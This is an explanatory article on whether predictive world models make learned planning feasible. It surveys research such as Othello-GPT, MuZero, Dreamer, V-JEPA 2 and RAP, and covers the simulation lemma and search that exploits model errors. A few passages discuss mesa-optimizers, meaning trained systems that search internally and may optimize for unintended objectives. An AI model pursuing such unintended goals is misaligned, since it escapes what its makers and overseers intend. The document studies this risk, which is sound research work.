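# Do rich world models make learned planning and consequentialist agency feasible?

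## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

In artificial intelligence, a world model is an internal representation that a system can use to predict how its environment will change, including in response to actions. A planner chooses its actions by predicting and comparing their consequences. It needs something like a world model, but people disagree about how much else it needs. The leading AI systems of 2026 are large language models, which are first trained to predict text. If a good predictor already has most of what a planner needs, turning a text predictor into a system that acts for the sake of outcomes may take little more.

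### Basic terms

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. It turns an input, such as a passage of text or a list of moves in a game, into an output. The intermediate numbers it computes are called activations. A training program sets the weights. It runs the network on examples, uses a formula called the loss to measure how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. After enough repetitions, the network can do the task, though usually nobody knows how it does it.

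A predictor assigns probabilities to what comes next, or to what is true. A language model, for example, assigns a probability to every possible next word, or fragment of a word, given the text so far. A policy is a rule that maps what a system has observed to what it does. Engineers can get a policy by training a network to imitate recorded human actions, or by reinforcement learning, in which the system acts, receives a numerical reward, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more probable. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) makes the usual distinction between two kinds of reinforcement learning. Model-free methods train the policy from experience without explicitly building a model of the environment, while model-based methods build or learn such a model and use it to try out candidate actions in simulation.

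Trying out candidates is a form of search, which means generating possible actions or plans, scoring each one against an objective and keeping the best. The objective is the standard used to rank candidates, such as the estimated chance of winning in a chess program. A consequentialist agent, a term that implies no moral theory, is a system that chooses actions based on the outcomes it predicts they will cause.

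*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally, guided by an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a person looked through possible designs for one that would, but the cap is not an optimizer because it runs no search itself. Training is likewise a search through possible weights, with the loss as its objective, but this does not by itself make the trained network an optimizer. Good behaviour on some measure is therefore not enough to show that a system pursues that measure.

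### The argument in five steps

1. Training a network to predict its environment well gives it a world model. *(Likelihood)*
2. A world model can answer what would happen if the system took a given action. *(Possibility)*
3. A search over those answers, ranked by an objective, is a planner. *(Possibility)*
4. Search and an objective are small additions to a good world model. *(Likelihood)*
5. So capable predictors are close to being consequentialist agents. *(Likelihood, and the place where danger comes in)*

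The labels matter because critics attack different steps, and an objection to one often doesn't affect the others. Hardly anyone disputes that search plus a model makes a planner, which is nearly true by definition. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes planning in these terms, as using a world model and a goal to determine a policy. The paper's own theorem goes in the other direction, from competence at many goals to a world model.

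The claim that prediction yields a world model is much more contested. Melanie Mitchell's essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying of a network that has learned to predict the next word accurately that "it is learning a world model". Mitchell contrasts this with the view of other researchers that such networks do approximate retrieval from a vast memorized store. Accurate prediction does not guarantee a model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) points out that a lookup table of move sequences could perfectly predict the next board in tic-tac-toe, and that it would not help to call the table a model of the game. The defensible version of this step is therefore that large networks trained on data too varied to tabulate usually end up with some model of what produced the data.

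"Small additions" could mean two things. An engineer can add search from outside, with ordinary code that calls the predictor repeatedly and compares its answers. Or training might produce search inside the network, making it what Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer. The first could take an afternoon even if the second almost never happens, or happens only under unusual training, so evidence about one tells us little about the other.

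A conclusion about danger needs more premises than the list supplies. A car's route finder predicts the travel time of each candidate route and picks the quickest, so it meets the test for a consequentialist agent in a very narrow domain, but nobody considers it dangerous. Whether a planner is dangerous depends on how broad its world model is, what its objective is and how hard it is to correct. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a system may optimize when no one intended it to, and that it may optimize for the wrong thing. They also assume that a system that uses search will have a reasonably coherent objective, though they acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

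The best-known reply to the whole argument accepts the world model but rejects the conclusion, because prediction alone doesn't give a system goals. For example, a forecasting program may represent a hurricane in great detail without containing any preference for landfall over open sea. If this is right, the objective in step 4 is a substantial addition, because it distinguishes an agent from a predictor.

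### Where the idea comes from

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the British psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that thought works by imitating its subject in a way that takes little effort. An engineer can design a bridge mentally and know that it will bear a train, instead of building several bridges and sending a train over each. Craik's favourite comparison was Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations in the same way. Craik wrote that an organism carrying a "'small-scale model' of external reality and of its own possible actions" could try out alternatives and conclude which was best. That sentence already contains steps 2 and 3, but it doesn't explain how the organism gets the model.

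Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, described Dyna, a family of model-based reinforcement learning systems that learn by trial and error in the world and also plan with a learned model of it. In a navigation task, a simple Dyna system planned routes with its model while it was still learning that model. It was clear what did the planning in such a system, because its designer had built the model and the planning procedure as separate parts.

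The newer idea is that a network might develop the same parts without anyone building them in. The 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues made this a central topic in AI alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. The argument took its present form with the success of language models, because they are predictors with far broader knowledge than any hand-built planning model had.

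### Three things called a world model

Much of the disagreement over the first two steps comes from using one phrase for three different things.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define a world model as a network's representation of the present state of its environment, such as the positions of game pieces or the room a robot is in. Roughly, they require that some simple function can compute the state from the network's activations, and that no equally simple function can compute it from the raw input. They deliberately leave the effects of actions to later work.

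A network may also represent how states change. In Zhu's example, a network learns from unlabelled video to predict the next frame from the frames before it. Or a network may represent how actions change states, by predicting the next observation from the history and a specified action. Reinforcement learning researchers usually use "world model" in this last sense. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximation, with bounded error, to the probability of each next state given the current state and action.

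Mitchell's essay uses an analogy from Jacob Andreas of MIT that roughly fits here. A map of the solar system shows which planet is nearest the Sun. With an orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, you can predict where the planets will be tomorrow. But to predict how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier, you need a simulator that includes the forces.

Only the action model supports planning directly. Suppose a network has watched dashcam footage in which 95 of every 100 drivers brake when a pedestrian steps out. Asked what comes next, it will assign about 95 percent to the car slowing. That number is an average over what drivers do:

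P(next | past) = Σ P(action | past) × P(next | past, action), summed over the possible actions.

A planner choosing between braking and accelerating needs the last factor separately for each action, and the average does not provide it. Zhu therefore describes predictors that ignore the current action as limited for planning and control. What they have learned about motion and objects can still carry over to an action model, which may then need less action-labelled data. Another remedy is to train a second network, an inverse dynamics model, to infer which action would produce a given transition, although some predicted transitions may be impossible to produce with any available action.

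Language models do not fall clearly on either side of this division. Text often describes what people did and what happened next, so predicting the next word sometimes means predicting the result of an action. This point, which Zhu makes, is probably the best reason to think step 2 holds for language models at all. But what usually follows an action in recorded cases can differ from what would follow if the system took that action. In hospital records, for example, patients who receive the strongest drug may die more often, because doctors give it to the sickest. Even a predictor that had learned this pattern perfectly would mislead a planner deciding whether to prescribe the drug, unless the predictor could also account for how sick each patient was.

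### Othello-GPT and what came after

The standard illustration of step 1 is *Emergent World Representations*, in which Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-type network on 20 million randomly generated games of Othello, a board game in which a player captures discs by flanking them. The network saw only lists of moves, without the rules or a board. On games it had never seen, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. Memorization could not explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02 percent when the researchers left out of the training data all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of the game tree.

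The researchers then tested whether the network represented the board internally, using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations. Their best probes misclassified the state of a square 1.7 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. They also altered the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then checked whether the network's predictions matched the legal moves on the altered board. The edited network made an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for the unedited predictions. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could reach, which suggests that the network computed moves from its representation of the board.

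These probes were nonlinear, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the concern that the probe might have computed the board state itself instead of reading it from the model. Later work largely resolved this concern. Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a linear probe is enough if it classifies discs as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white, as Kniazev and Fijalkow recount in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026).

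Othello-GPT is a model of state, and Richens and colleagues class it as one. But its inputs are moves, so one can append a candidate move to the list and read off the board that would result. This makes the step from a state model to an action model very short, because moves are the only events in this toy world. The network was not trained to win, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it prefers one resulting board to another. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) examines how the network represents the rules of play. Probes on the network's activations separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish three kinds of violation: playing on an occupied square, failing to flank, and moving out of turn. The paper leaves causal tests to future work, so the evidence that the network uses a representation of the rules is weaker than the evidence that it uses its representation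 of the board.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) is the sharpest challenge to step 1. They trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it could accurately predict trajectories even in solar systems it had not seen. Then they briefly trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, using a small set of examples. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should do this easily, but this one predicted the forces poorly. The law of gravity implied by its predictions made no physical sense, and it differed across subsets of the data. They also found that Othello networks adapting to new tasks tended to generalize based on which next moves were legal, more than on the board position.

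That last result makes sense given the training. Two different boards with the same legal moves call for the same prediction, so telling them apart has little direct benefit for a network trained only to predict the next move. Kniazev and Fijalkow's experiment fits the same pattern. Their network, trained on step-by-step Sudoku solutions, represents which digits are present in each row, column and box, and linear probes recovered this information perfectly from its middle layers. Probes for the digit in each cell were only 80 percent accurate. Editing the row, column and box information changed the network's top prediction in 99 percent of cases.

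Step 1 therefore seems right, but in a weaker form than its defenders sometimes give it. Training for prediction produces internal models that networks use, at least in these small worlds, but each model is shaped by what the network was trained to predict. A planner will need other information, such as what force acts on a planet or which of two board positions with the same legal moves is better.

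## How does adding a search turn a predictor into a planner?

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel across a warehouse, and someone has given it four plans. For each plan, the robot's world model estimates the chance that the parcel arrives and the chance that the robot damages something on the way.

| Plan | Delivery | Damage | Delivery − 2 × damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
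| C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

A program that maximises the chance of delivery picks plan A. One that subtracts twice the chance of damage from the chance of delivery picks B, and one that minimises the chance of delivery picks D. With other weights on damage, A scores highest below 0.8, B between 0.8 and 6, and C above 6. The model's eight numbers are the same in every case, and without an objective the program can only return the table.

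This example shows step 3 of the argument in its simplest form, and there isn't much in it to dispute. Step 4, the claim that search and an objective are small additions, is harder to judge from this example because the four plans were given in advance. A real planner has to find a good plan among a very large number of bad ones.

### Model-predictive control

Engineers often plan with a model by using model-predictive control, which repeats a short loop:

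1. Propose a set of candidate action sequences, each a few steps long.
2. Roll each one out in the model. The model predicts the state after the first action, then takes that prediction as the starting point for the second action, and so on.
3. Score the predicted outcomes against the objective.
4. Carry out the first action of the best sequence and discard the rest of it.
5. Observe what actually happened and start again.

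Discarding most of the plan gives the program a chance to correct for prediction errors and outside disturbances after each new observation, as Zhu explains.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, used this loop to control robot arms. They began with a pure predictor. Its encoder, a network that turns images into lists of numbers, learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting the encoded version of each clip's hidden parts. Because it predicted encodings, it could ignore details such as the position of every leaf on a tree. The videos had no action labels, so at this stage the network could not predict the effects of a robot's own movements.

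The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a second network to predict the next encoded frame from the current one and a proposed movement. They trained it on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings, including failed attempts, and used no rewards or task descriptions.

The objective was a photograph. An operator supplied a picture of the desired result, and the planner looked for actions that would bring the predicted scene as close to it as possible:

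best plan = the actions a₁ … a_T that minimise ‖ predicted encoding after a₁ … a_T − encoding of the goal photograph ‖

To find such actions, the program sampled 800 movements at random, kept the best few, sampled 800 more around those, and did this for ten rounds. Choosing one movement took 16 seconds. The arm then moved, the camera took a new picture, and the program searched again.

Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories whose robots did not appear in the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a policy that imitates recorded robot actions. Octo had learned from over a million recordings, while the second V-JEPA 2 network had learned from about 23,000.

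| Task | V-JEPA 2 with planning | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Each task had only twenty trials, and the researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. Still, most of the gaps are large, so this is good evidence for the optimistic reading of step 4. With a modest amount of action data, a search that fits in a few lines of code and a picture of the goal, the predictor could do things that nobody had trained it to do.

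The pick-and-place results depended on people to do the long-range planning. They supplied two intermediate photographs, one of the arm gripping the object and one of the object near its destination, and the program switched between them on a fixed schedule. In the timed tests, the planner searched only one movement ahead. Given only the final photograph, such a planner may fail to reach for the object, because an empty hand beside a cup looks no more like the goal than an empty hand somewhere else.

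### Why search is expensive

With 10 possible actions at each of 10 steps, there are 10 billion possible plans. The V-JEPA 2 planner made about 500 predictions a second on one graphics processor. At that speed, checking every plan would take more than eight months, even if plans that start the same way shared their early predictions. Doubling the plan to 20 steps would multiply the number of plans by 10 billion.

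A more detailed model can make this worse. Assran and colleagues also ran the loop with Cosmos, a video-generation model trained on 20 million hours of video. Even with only a tenth as many samples per round, Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, so a single pick-and-place attempt would have lasted over an hour. It never succeeded at pick-and-place. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since Cosmos got fewer samples, but a planner has to query its model thousands of times, so the speed of each prediction matters as well as its quality.

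Planners avoid most of this computation in two ways. Good proposals reduce the number of actions to consider at each step. If only 2 of the 10 actions are worth trying, there are 1,024 ten-step plans instead of 10 billion. A value function, a learned estimate of how well things will go from a given state, reduces the number of steps to simulate. If the planner can stop after 3 steps and use that estimate, it needs to check only 1,000 plans, or 8 if it also considers only 2 actions at each step.

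In principle, a good predictor needs only a search and an objective to become a planner. For any task longer than a few steps, though, a usable planner also needs good proposals and a value function, and how much work remains depends on where these come from.

### MuZero: learning what to search

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and 57 Atari video games from its own play, without being given their rules.

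MuZero has three learned parts. One turns the current board or screen into an internal state. Another takes an internal state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next internal state. The last takes an internal state and outputs a policy, meaning a probability for each action, and a value. To choose a move, the program builds a tree of possible futures, one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts from the present position and follows the action with the highest score at every branch:

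score(a) = Q(a) + 1.25 × P(a) × √N ÷ (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value that earlier simulations found after action a, P(a) is the policy's probability for that action, N(a) is how often the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries across all actions at that branch. In the full formula, the factor 1.25 grows slowly with N. When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, the network adds a new state there and estimates its value. The program then uses that estimate to update the averages along the path. After all the simulations, the program favours the move it tried most often.

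Under this formula, proposals save work by limiting which moves the search tries. Suppose that after 100 simulations the best move has an average value of 0.6. An untried move with a policy probability of 0.01 scores only 0.125, so the search ignores it. With a probability of 0.1 it would score 1.25, and the search would try it next. MuZero used 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so 800 simulations could not cover every move and reply.

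A search usually finds better moves than the policy would pick alone, so training adjusts the policy to match the search's choices and the value function to match how games turn out. The next search then starts from better proposals and estimates. Trained this way, MuZero matched the superhuman play of AlphaZero, an earlier program whose designers had given it the rules.

By the end of training, MuZero's policy provided much of the benefit of its search. In Atari, MuZero played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy, and improvement levelled off at around 100 simulations. In Go, by contrast, it kept improving with searches up to a hundred times longer than those it had trained on. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) found that, in most of the environments studied, search helped MuZero mainly by giving the policy better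 targets to learn from and by producing more informative experience. Simple, shallow planning often did as well as deeper planning.

MuZero shows that learned planning works very well, but it is weaker evidence that predictors are close to being planners. The objective shaped its model from the start, because the model was trained to predict only rewards, values and the search's choices. Its internal states don't have to contain enough information to reconstruct the board. Learning the policy and value function also took a lot of data, since the main Atari version trained on 20 billion frames of play.

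### Dreamer: planning before acting

A planner can also do its searching in advance. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version of Dreamer, which learns a model of its environment and uses reinforcement learning to train a policy in futures simulated by that model. In the real environment, Dreamer can simply follow the policy. This is a form of amortized planning, in which the system compares futures during training so that it doesn't have to do so again at every decision.

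Dreamer outperformed specialised methods on more than 150 tasks, using the same settings for all of them. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* from scratch, without human data or training on a series of easier tasks. Collecting diamonds takes a long chain of preparatory steps, and Dreamer's developers present it as a test of farsighted strategy.

This version of Dreamer learned its model while playing. Its successor, Dreamer 4, is closer to the argument's case because it learned from a fixed collection of recorded play. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), its policy then practised entirely inside the resulting model, which had 2 billion adjustable settings, rather than in the real game. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds this way. It also did better than policies that only imitated the recordings, so the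 model must have held useful information about actions beyond those the recorded players usually took.

As Zhu points out, training a policy on simulated trajectories still requires a reward, either from a network trained to predict rewards or from a separate judge of success. In the warehouse example, Dreamer's method could train a policy that reliably follows plan A, B or D, depending on the reward.

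### Searching a sequence model's own predictions

The most direct test of step 3 would keep one trained predictor fixed and vary only the criterion the search ranks by. Janner, Li and Levine (2021) came close with the Trajectory Transformer in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*. They represented recordings of simulated robots as long sequences of states, actions and rewards, and trained a small GPT-type network to predict each item from the ones before it, as a language model predicts words.

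The researchers then generated plans with beam search, a standard technique for producing text. It keeps a fixed number of promising partial sequences, extends each one, keeps the best results and repeats. Ranking the sequences by probability produces behaviour like that in the recordings, while ranking them by predicted reward produces behaviour that seeks reward. Ranking by reward gave an average score of 78.9 on nine simulated walking and running datasets, most of them from mediocre or half-trained robots, where 100 is expert performance. Plain imitation of the same recordings scored 47.7. To make the robot head for a particular place, the researchers put the desired final state at the front of the sequence, and the network filled in a route.

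This works like the four-plan table, with a real network making the predictions. But the recordings included rewards, so the network had learned to predict the quantity that the search would maximise. A predictor trained on data without rewards would need another source for the score.

Ranking by immediate reward also risks making the planner short-sighted. Janner and colleagues therefore trained the network to predict the total future reward from each point and used this prediction as a rough value function. It was good enough for walking and running, but not for a set of mazes in which a four-legged robot gets a reward only at the exit and no single recording covers the whole route. For the mazes, they used a value function trained by a separate reinforcement learning method. The planner then averaged 84.0, compared with 63.2 for the method that had supplied the value function and 10.9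 for imitation. Search therefore added a lot, but only once a good value function was available. It was also slow, taking up to several seconds per action.

### Asking for a high return

A predictor can produce something like a plan without any search. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a similar network to predict each action in a recording from the situation so far and the total reward collected in the rest of the recording, called the return. When the system acts, an operator sets a high target return, and the network predicts what a robot that was going to get that return would do next. The program carries out that action, lowers the target by any reward received, and asks the network for the next action.

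Bayes' rule shows why this can work:

P(action | situation, return) ∝ P(action | situation) × P(return | situation, action)

The first factor on the right is how common the action is in the recordings. The second is how often it led to the requested return. Conditioning on a high return therefore favours actions with good consequences, although the program never lists or compares alternatives. Chen and colleagues trained a network only on random walks through a small graph, and it produced shortest paths when they conditioned it on the highest possible return.

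But the action that usually precedes a high return may not be the best one. Suppose a safe action always returns 50, and a gamble returns 100 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, for an average of 10. If the operator asks for a return of 100, a perfect predictor will choose the gamble every time, because only the gamble ever returns 100.

The Decision Transformer also has trouble combining parts of different recordings. If one recording goes from the entrance of a maze to the middle and another goes from the middle to the exit, the model has no successful trip from the entrance to imitate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls this the method's central limitation. In the comparison by Janner and colleagues, the Decision Transformer scored 74.7 on walking and running, close to the result with search, but zero in the four larger mazes.

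Chen and colleagues describe their system as "fundamentally model-free in nature". On most of the tasks they examined, it did about as well as the best version of a much simpler method that imitates only the highest-scoring recordings. It seems fairer to call it a policy with an adjustable target than a planner. The adjustable target still matters because it lets an operator steer a predictor towards an outcome just by changing its input.

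### Language models under external search

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) ran the classic experiment with language models in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, usually known as RAP. They used LLaMA-33B, a weak model by 2026 standards, without retraining it. One of their tests was Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a required order.

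RAP builds a tree of possible moves, much as MuZero does. For each candidate move, the program gives the language model a description of the blocks and prompts it to predict their arrangement after the move. The move's score is the sum of two numbers, one for how probable the move is according to the language model and one for how many of the goal's conditions the new arrangement meets. The program explores promising branches further and backtracks from bad ones.

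| Method | 2-step puzzles | 4-step | 6-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, one written plan | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, best of ten plans | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B with RAP, 20 iterations | 100% | 88% | 42% |
| GPT-4, one written plan | 50% | 63% | 40% |

The second row counts a puzzle as solved if any of ten plans works. This barely helps, so RAP's success can't come simply from having more attempts. The language model could predict the effect of one move far more reliably than it could write a whole plan. The search used those predictions to build plans, which made the weaker model roughly as good as GPT-4 on the hardest puzzles in this set.

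*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, describes RAP as using one language model to propose actions, predict states and supply rewards. In Blocksworld, however, the program itself generated the legal moves from the puzzle's rules and checked each predicted arrangement against the goal. Without these steps, the search would have had many more moves to consider and a much less reliable score. *Chain-in-Tree* (2025) notes that RAP needs a numerical reward or value to guide it, but does not specify how to compute one. The paper's Blocksworld tests, which used Claude models, covered only ten puzzles because each call to the model cost money.

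On school mathematics problems, RAP also used the language model to score each step. It asked the model whether the step was useful and checked how consistently the model gave the same answer. With ten iterations, RAP solved 48.6 percent of the problems. Writing out ten solutions without search and taking the most common answer solved 46.8 percent. The gain from search was far smaller without an external check on success, although the tasks are too different for a strict comparison.

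More recently, researchers have trained language models specifically to predict the results of actions. Zhu lists several systems for web agents, including WebDreamer and WebWorld, in which a language model simulates an action's results so that an agent can compare options before choosing.

### How much a rich model supplies

A rich predictor supplies proposals with the least computation. A network trained on human behaviour already gives sensible actions a higher probability than senseless ones, so sampling from it removes most of the 10 billion plans without extra computation. What a world model has learned can also help a policy that doesn't search. In the Dreamer 4 experiments, policies trained to imitate recorded play did better when they started from the world model's internal representations than when they started from Gemma 3, a general-purpose model from Google, or from scratch.

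Value functions are more of a problem, because a predictor can only learn how situations usually turn out for whoever was acting in its training data. A chess position that amateurs usually lose may be an easy win for a grandmaster, and a planner that relied on the amateurs' results would avoid it. Janner and colleagues note that their own value estimates describe the robots in the recordings, not the better planner built from them. Estimating values for the better planner takes further training towards a particular objective. Hao and colleagues found a similar weakness in RAP, where the probability the language model gave to a move was usually a good guide when the goal was a few steps away but less reliable when the goal was distant.

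Step 4 therefore holds best for short tasks, and for long ones where somebody can supply intermediate goals or a test of progress that is easy to run. On other long tasks, the value function can be a large addition, and a new objective may require a new value function. For the warehouse robot, an estimate of how likely the parcel is to arrive from each corridor would help a planner whose objective is delivery, and with the sign reversed it would help the saboteur. It would not measure the risk of damage, so a planner whose objective included damage would have to learn to estimate that risk separately.

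## How accurate must the model be before planning on it works?

Suppose a world model predicts each step of a plan correctly with probability 0.99, and one wrong step spoils everything after it. A 100-step rollout will then be entirely correct only about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 0.999 per step, the chance rises to about 90 percent. The two models would score almost the same on a one-step test, but only the more accurate one is much use for a 100-step plan.

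In practice, some errors disappear, as when the model places a robot arm a centimetre too far left but the arm comes to rest against the same wall anyway. Others grow, because the model uses its own slightly wrong prediction as the input for the next one. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trained a network to predict a planet's next position from its earlier ones, then had it continue an orbit for 50 steps from its own predictions. The first error was small, but the predicted planet often ended up in the sun or far out in space. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training greatly reduced the problem, because the network then learned to predict from slightly wrong inputs.

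### The simulation lemma

The standard result on how a model's errors affect a plan's value is the simulation lemma, which dates from 2002. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the original version as:

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R ÷ (1 − γ) + γ ε_T ÷ (2(1 − γ)²)

V is the total reward a policy can expect in the real environment, and V̂ is the total the model predicts for the same policy. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less, so the total depends mainly on the next 1 ÷ (1 − γ) steps. ε_R is the model's largest error in predicting a reward. ε_T is its largest error in predicting the next state, measured by adding up the errors in the probabilities of all possible next states. Moving 1 percent of the probability from the right states to wrong ones counts as 0.02, because the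 right states' probabilities are then 0.01 too low in total and the wrong states' are 0.01 too high.

The second term grows with the square of the horizon. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps and no policy can collect more than 100. If a model gets every reward right but misplaces 1 percent of the probability at each step, the lemma allows an error of 99, which is almost no guarantee at all. Lobel and Parr show that the original lemma overcounts, because over many steps it lets the model misplace more than all of the probability. Their tighter bound is

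1 ÷ (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) ÷ (1 − γ(1 − ε_T ÷ 2)),

which comes to about 50 in this example. Nobody can improve on it without further assumptions, because they also construct a case that reaches it. In that case the real environment pays 1 at every step, while the model includes a 1 percent chance per step of falling into a state that pays nothing.

Both bounds limit how much one policy's value can differ between two environments. A planner also has to choose a policy, and the model's errors may make the best policy look worse than it is and the chosen one look better. Lobel and Parr therefore double the bound for a policy optimised in the model. In the example, the doubled bound is nearly 100, so the chosen policy could be almost worthless. If only 0.1 percent of the probability is misplaced at each step, the doubled bound is about 18.

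These are worst cases, and most models will do better. But *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the lemma uses the largest error over all states and actions, while training any predictor reduces its average error on the collected data. The survey gives a second version of the lemma that adds a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. This term is rarely negligible, because planners are meant to find better actions than those in the data.

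### How search finds the model's mistakes

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that are equally good, and the model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error. On average, the highest estimate will be about 3.2 standard deviations too high, compared with about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 plans. This happens even if the model has no bias towards any particular plan, because picking the highest estimate favours plans whose errors happen to be large and positive.

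Search can still help when the model's estimates contain errors. If the plans' true values vary about as much as those errors, half of the winner's apparent lead is real, and a wider search still finds better plans on average. The serious problem arises when the errors are much larger for some plans than for others, because a wider search then reaches more of the plans that the model gets badly wrong, which are often unlike anything in the training data.

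Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested a planner by executing its current plan after every round of search. One test used DINO-WM, which predicts encoded images much as V-JEPA 2 does, in a simulated task called Wall, where an agent must go through a door into another room. The planner used the same search method as V-JEPA 2's, with 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds. Its plan solved 56 percent of 148 problems after 11 rounds but only 39 percent after 30, even though the predicted distance from the goal kept falling through all 30 rounds. When the search was extended to 60 rounds, success fell to 28 percent.

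At round 10, about 85 percent of the predicted difference between two plans was real. By round 20, only 44 percent was, so the planner was selecting mostly for the model's errors. This kind of exploitation is common, but some planners show little of it. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and search method. In seven, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 percent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, and in the other six it failed on at most 8 percent.

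On Wall, the cause was a fault in the training data. For each unit of action, the images showed the agent moving two units while the recorded positions changed by one. The model learned this mismatch, and its error on held-out data looked normal. After the model was trained further on corrected positions, the full 30-round search solved 82 percent of the problems.

The fault was hard to guard against without knowing about it. Limiting actions to the range in the training data raised success on Wall only to 52 percent. It didn't help in a task where a robot arm moves a cube, because most of the failing plans there combined ordinary actions in ways that the model mispredicted. The predicted distance from the goal was also little better than chance at separating failing plans from working ones.

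In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 GPT-type networks on chess games and deliberately searched for their errors. The networks trained on the most data predicted legal moves at least 99.75 percent of the time on test games. They then had an opponent choose legal moves that made an illegal reply as probable as possible. Against a network trained on ten million random games, this opponent forced an illegal move in 97 percent of games. An opponent that played the network's own most probable moves did so in 17 percent. An ordinary planner is a less severe test than the first opponent, because it runs only into errors that make a plan look good. But the gap between 17 and 97 percent shows that testing a model on typical play can greatly underestimate how often a search will find errors.

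### Good predictions from an incoherent map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, use a simple game to show why legal moves are weak evidence of a world model. Players drop discs into seven columns, each of which can hold 1,000 discs. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal choice in more than 99 percent of positions.

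Their main experiment used turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Given a start and a destination, a network trained on shortest routes produced the true shortest route 97 percent of the time. Nearly all its turns were legal, and a probe could read the current intersection from its activations 91 percent of the time. The researchers then checked whether the network allowed the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination. The network scored 0.10, where a coherent map would score 1.

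This mattered once the network was forced off its chosen route. When none of its turns were changed, it completed a valid route 99 percent of the time. When the researchers gave each turn a 1 percent chance of being replaced by the legal turn that the network rated lowest, it completed 66 percent of routes, and with a 10 percent chance it completed only 6 percent. A network trained on random walks through the city still completed 93 percent of its routes when half of its turns were replaced. A planner trying unusual actions is in a similar position to a driver on a detour, so random behaviour can be better training data for it than competent behaviour.

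Vafa and colleagues developed a broader test, the inductive-bias probe, for their 2025 work on planetary orbits. They briefly trained a network on many small, made-up tasks whose answers depended only on the true state of the world. Then they checked whether its answers matched for inputs with the same state and differed for inputs with different states. The orbit network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in planets' positions, but on the probe it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. A network trained on a track with five positions always predicted legal steps, yet it scored only 0.48 out of 1 for giving consistent answers to inputs that led to the same position.

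In a reply to the orbit result, Liu and colleagues blame part of the failure on how the original network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and varied how many earlier positions the network could use. With only the last two positions, a linear probe could read the gravitational force from the network almost perfectly. With 100, the force was harder to read, and the network represented the shape of the whole ellipse instead.

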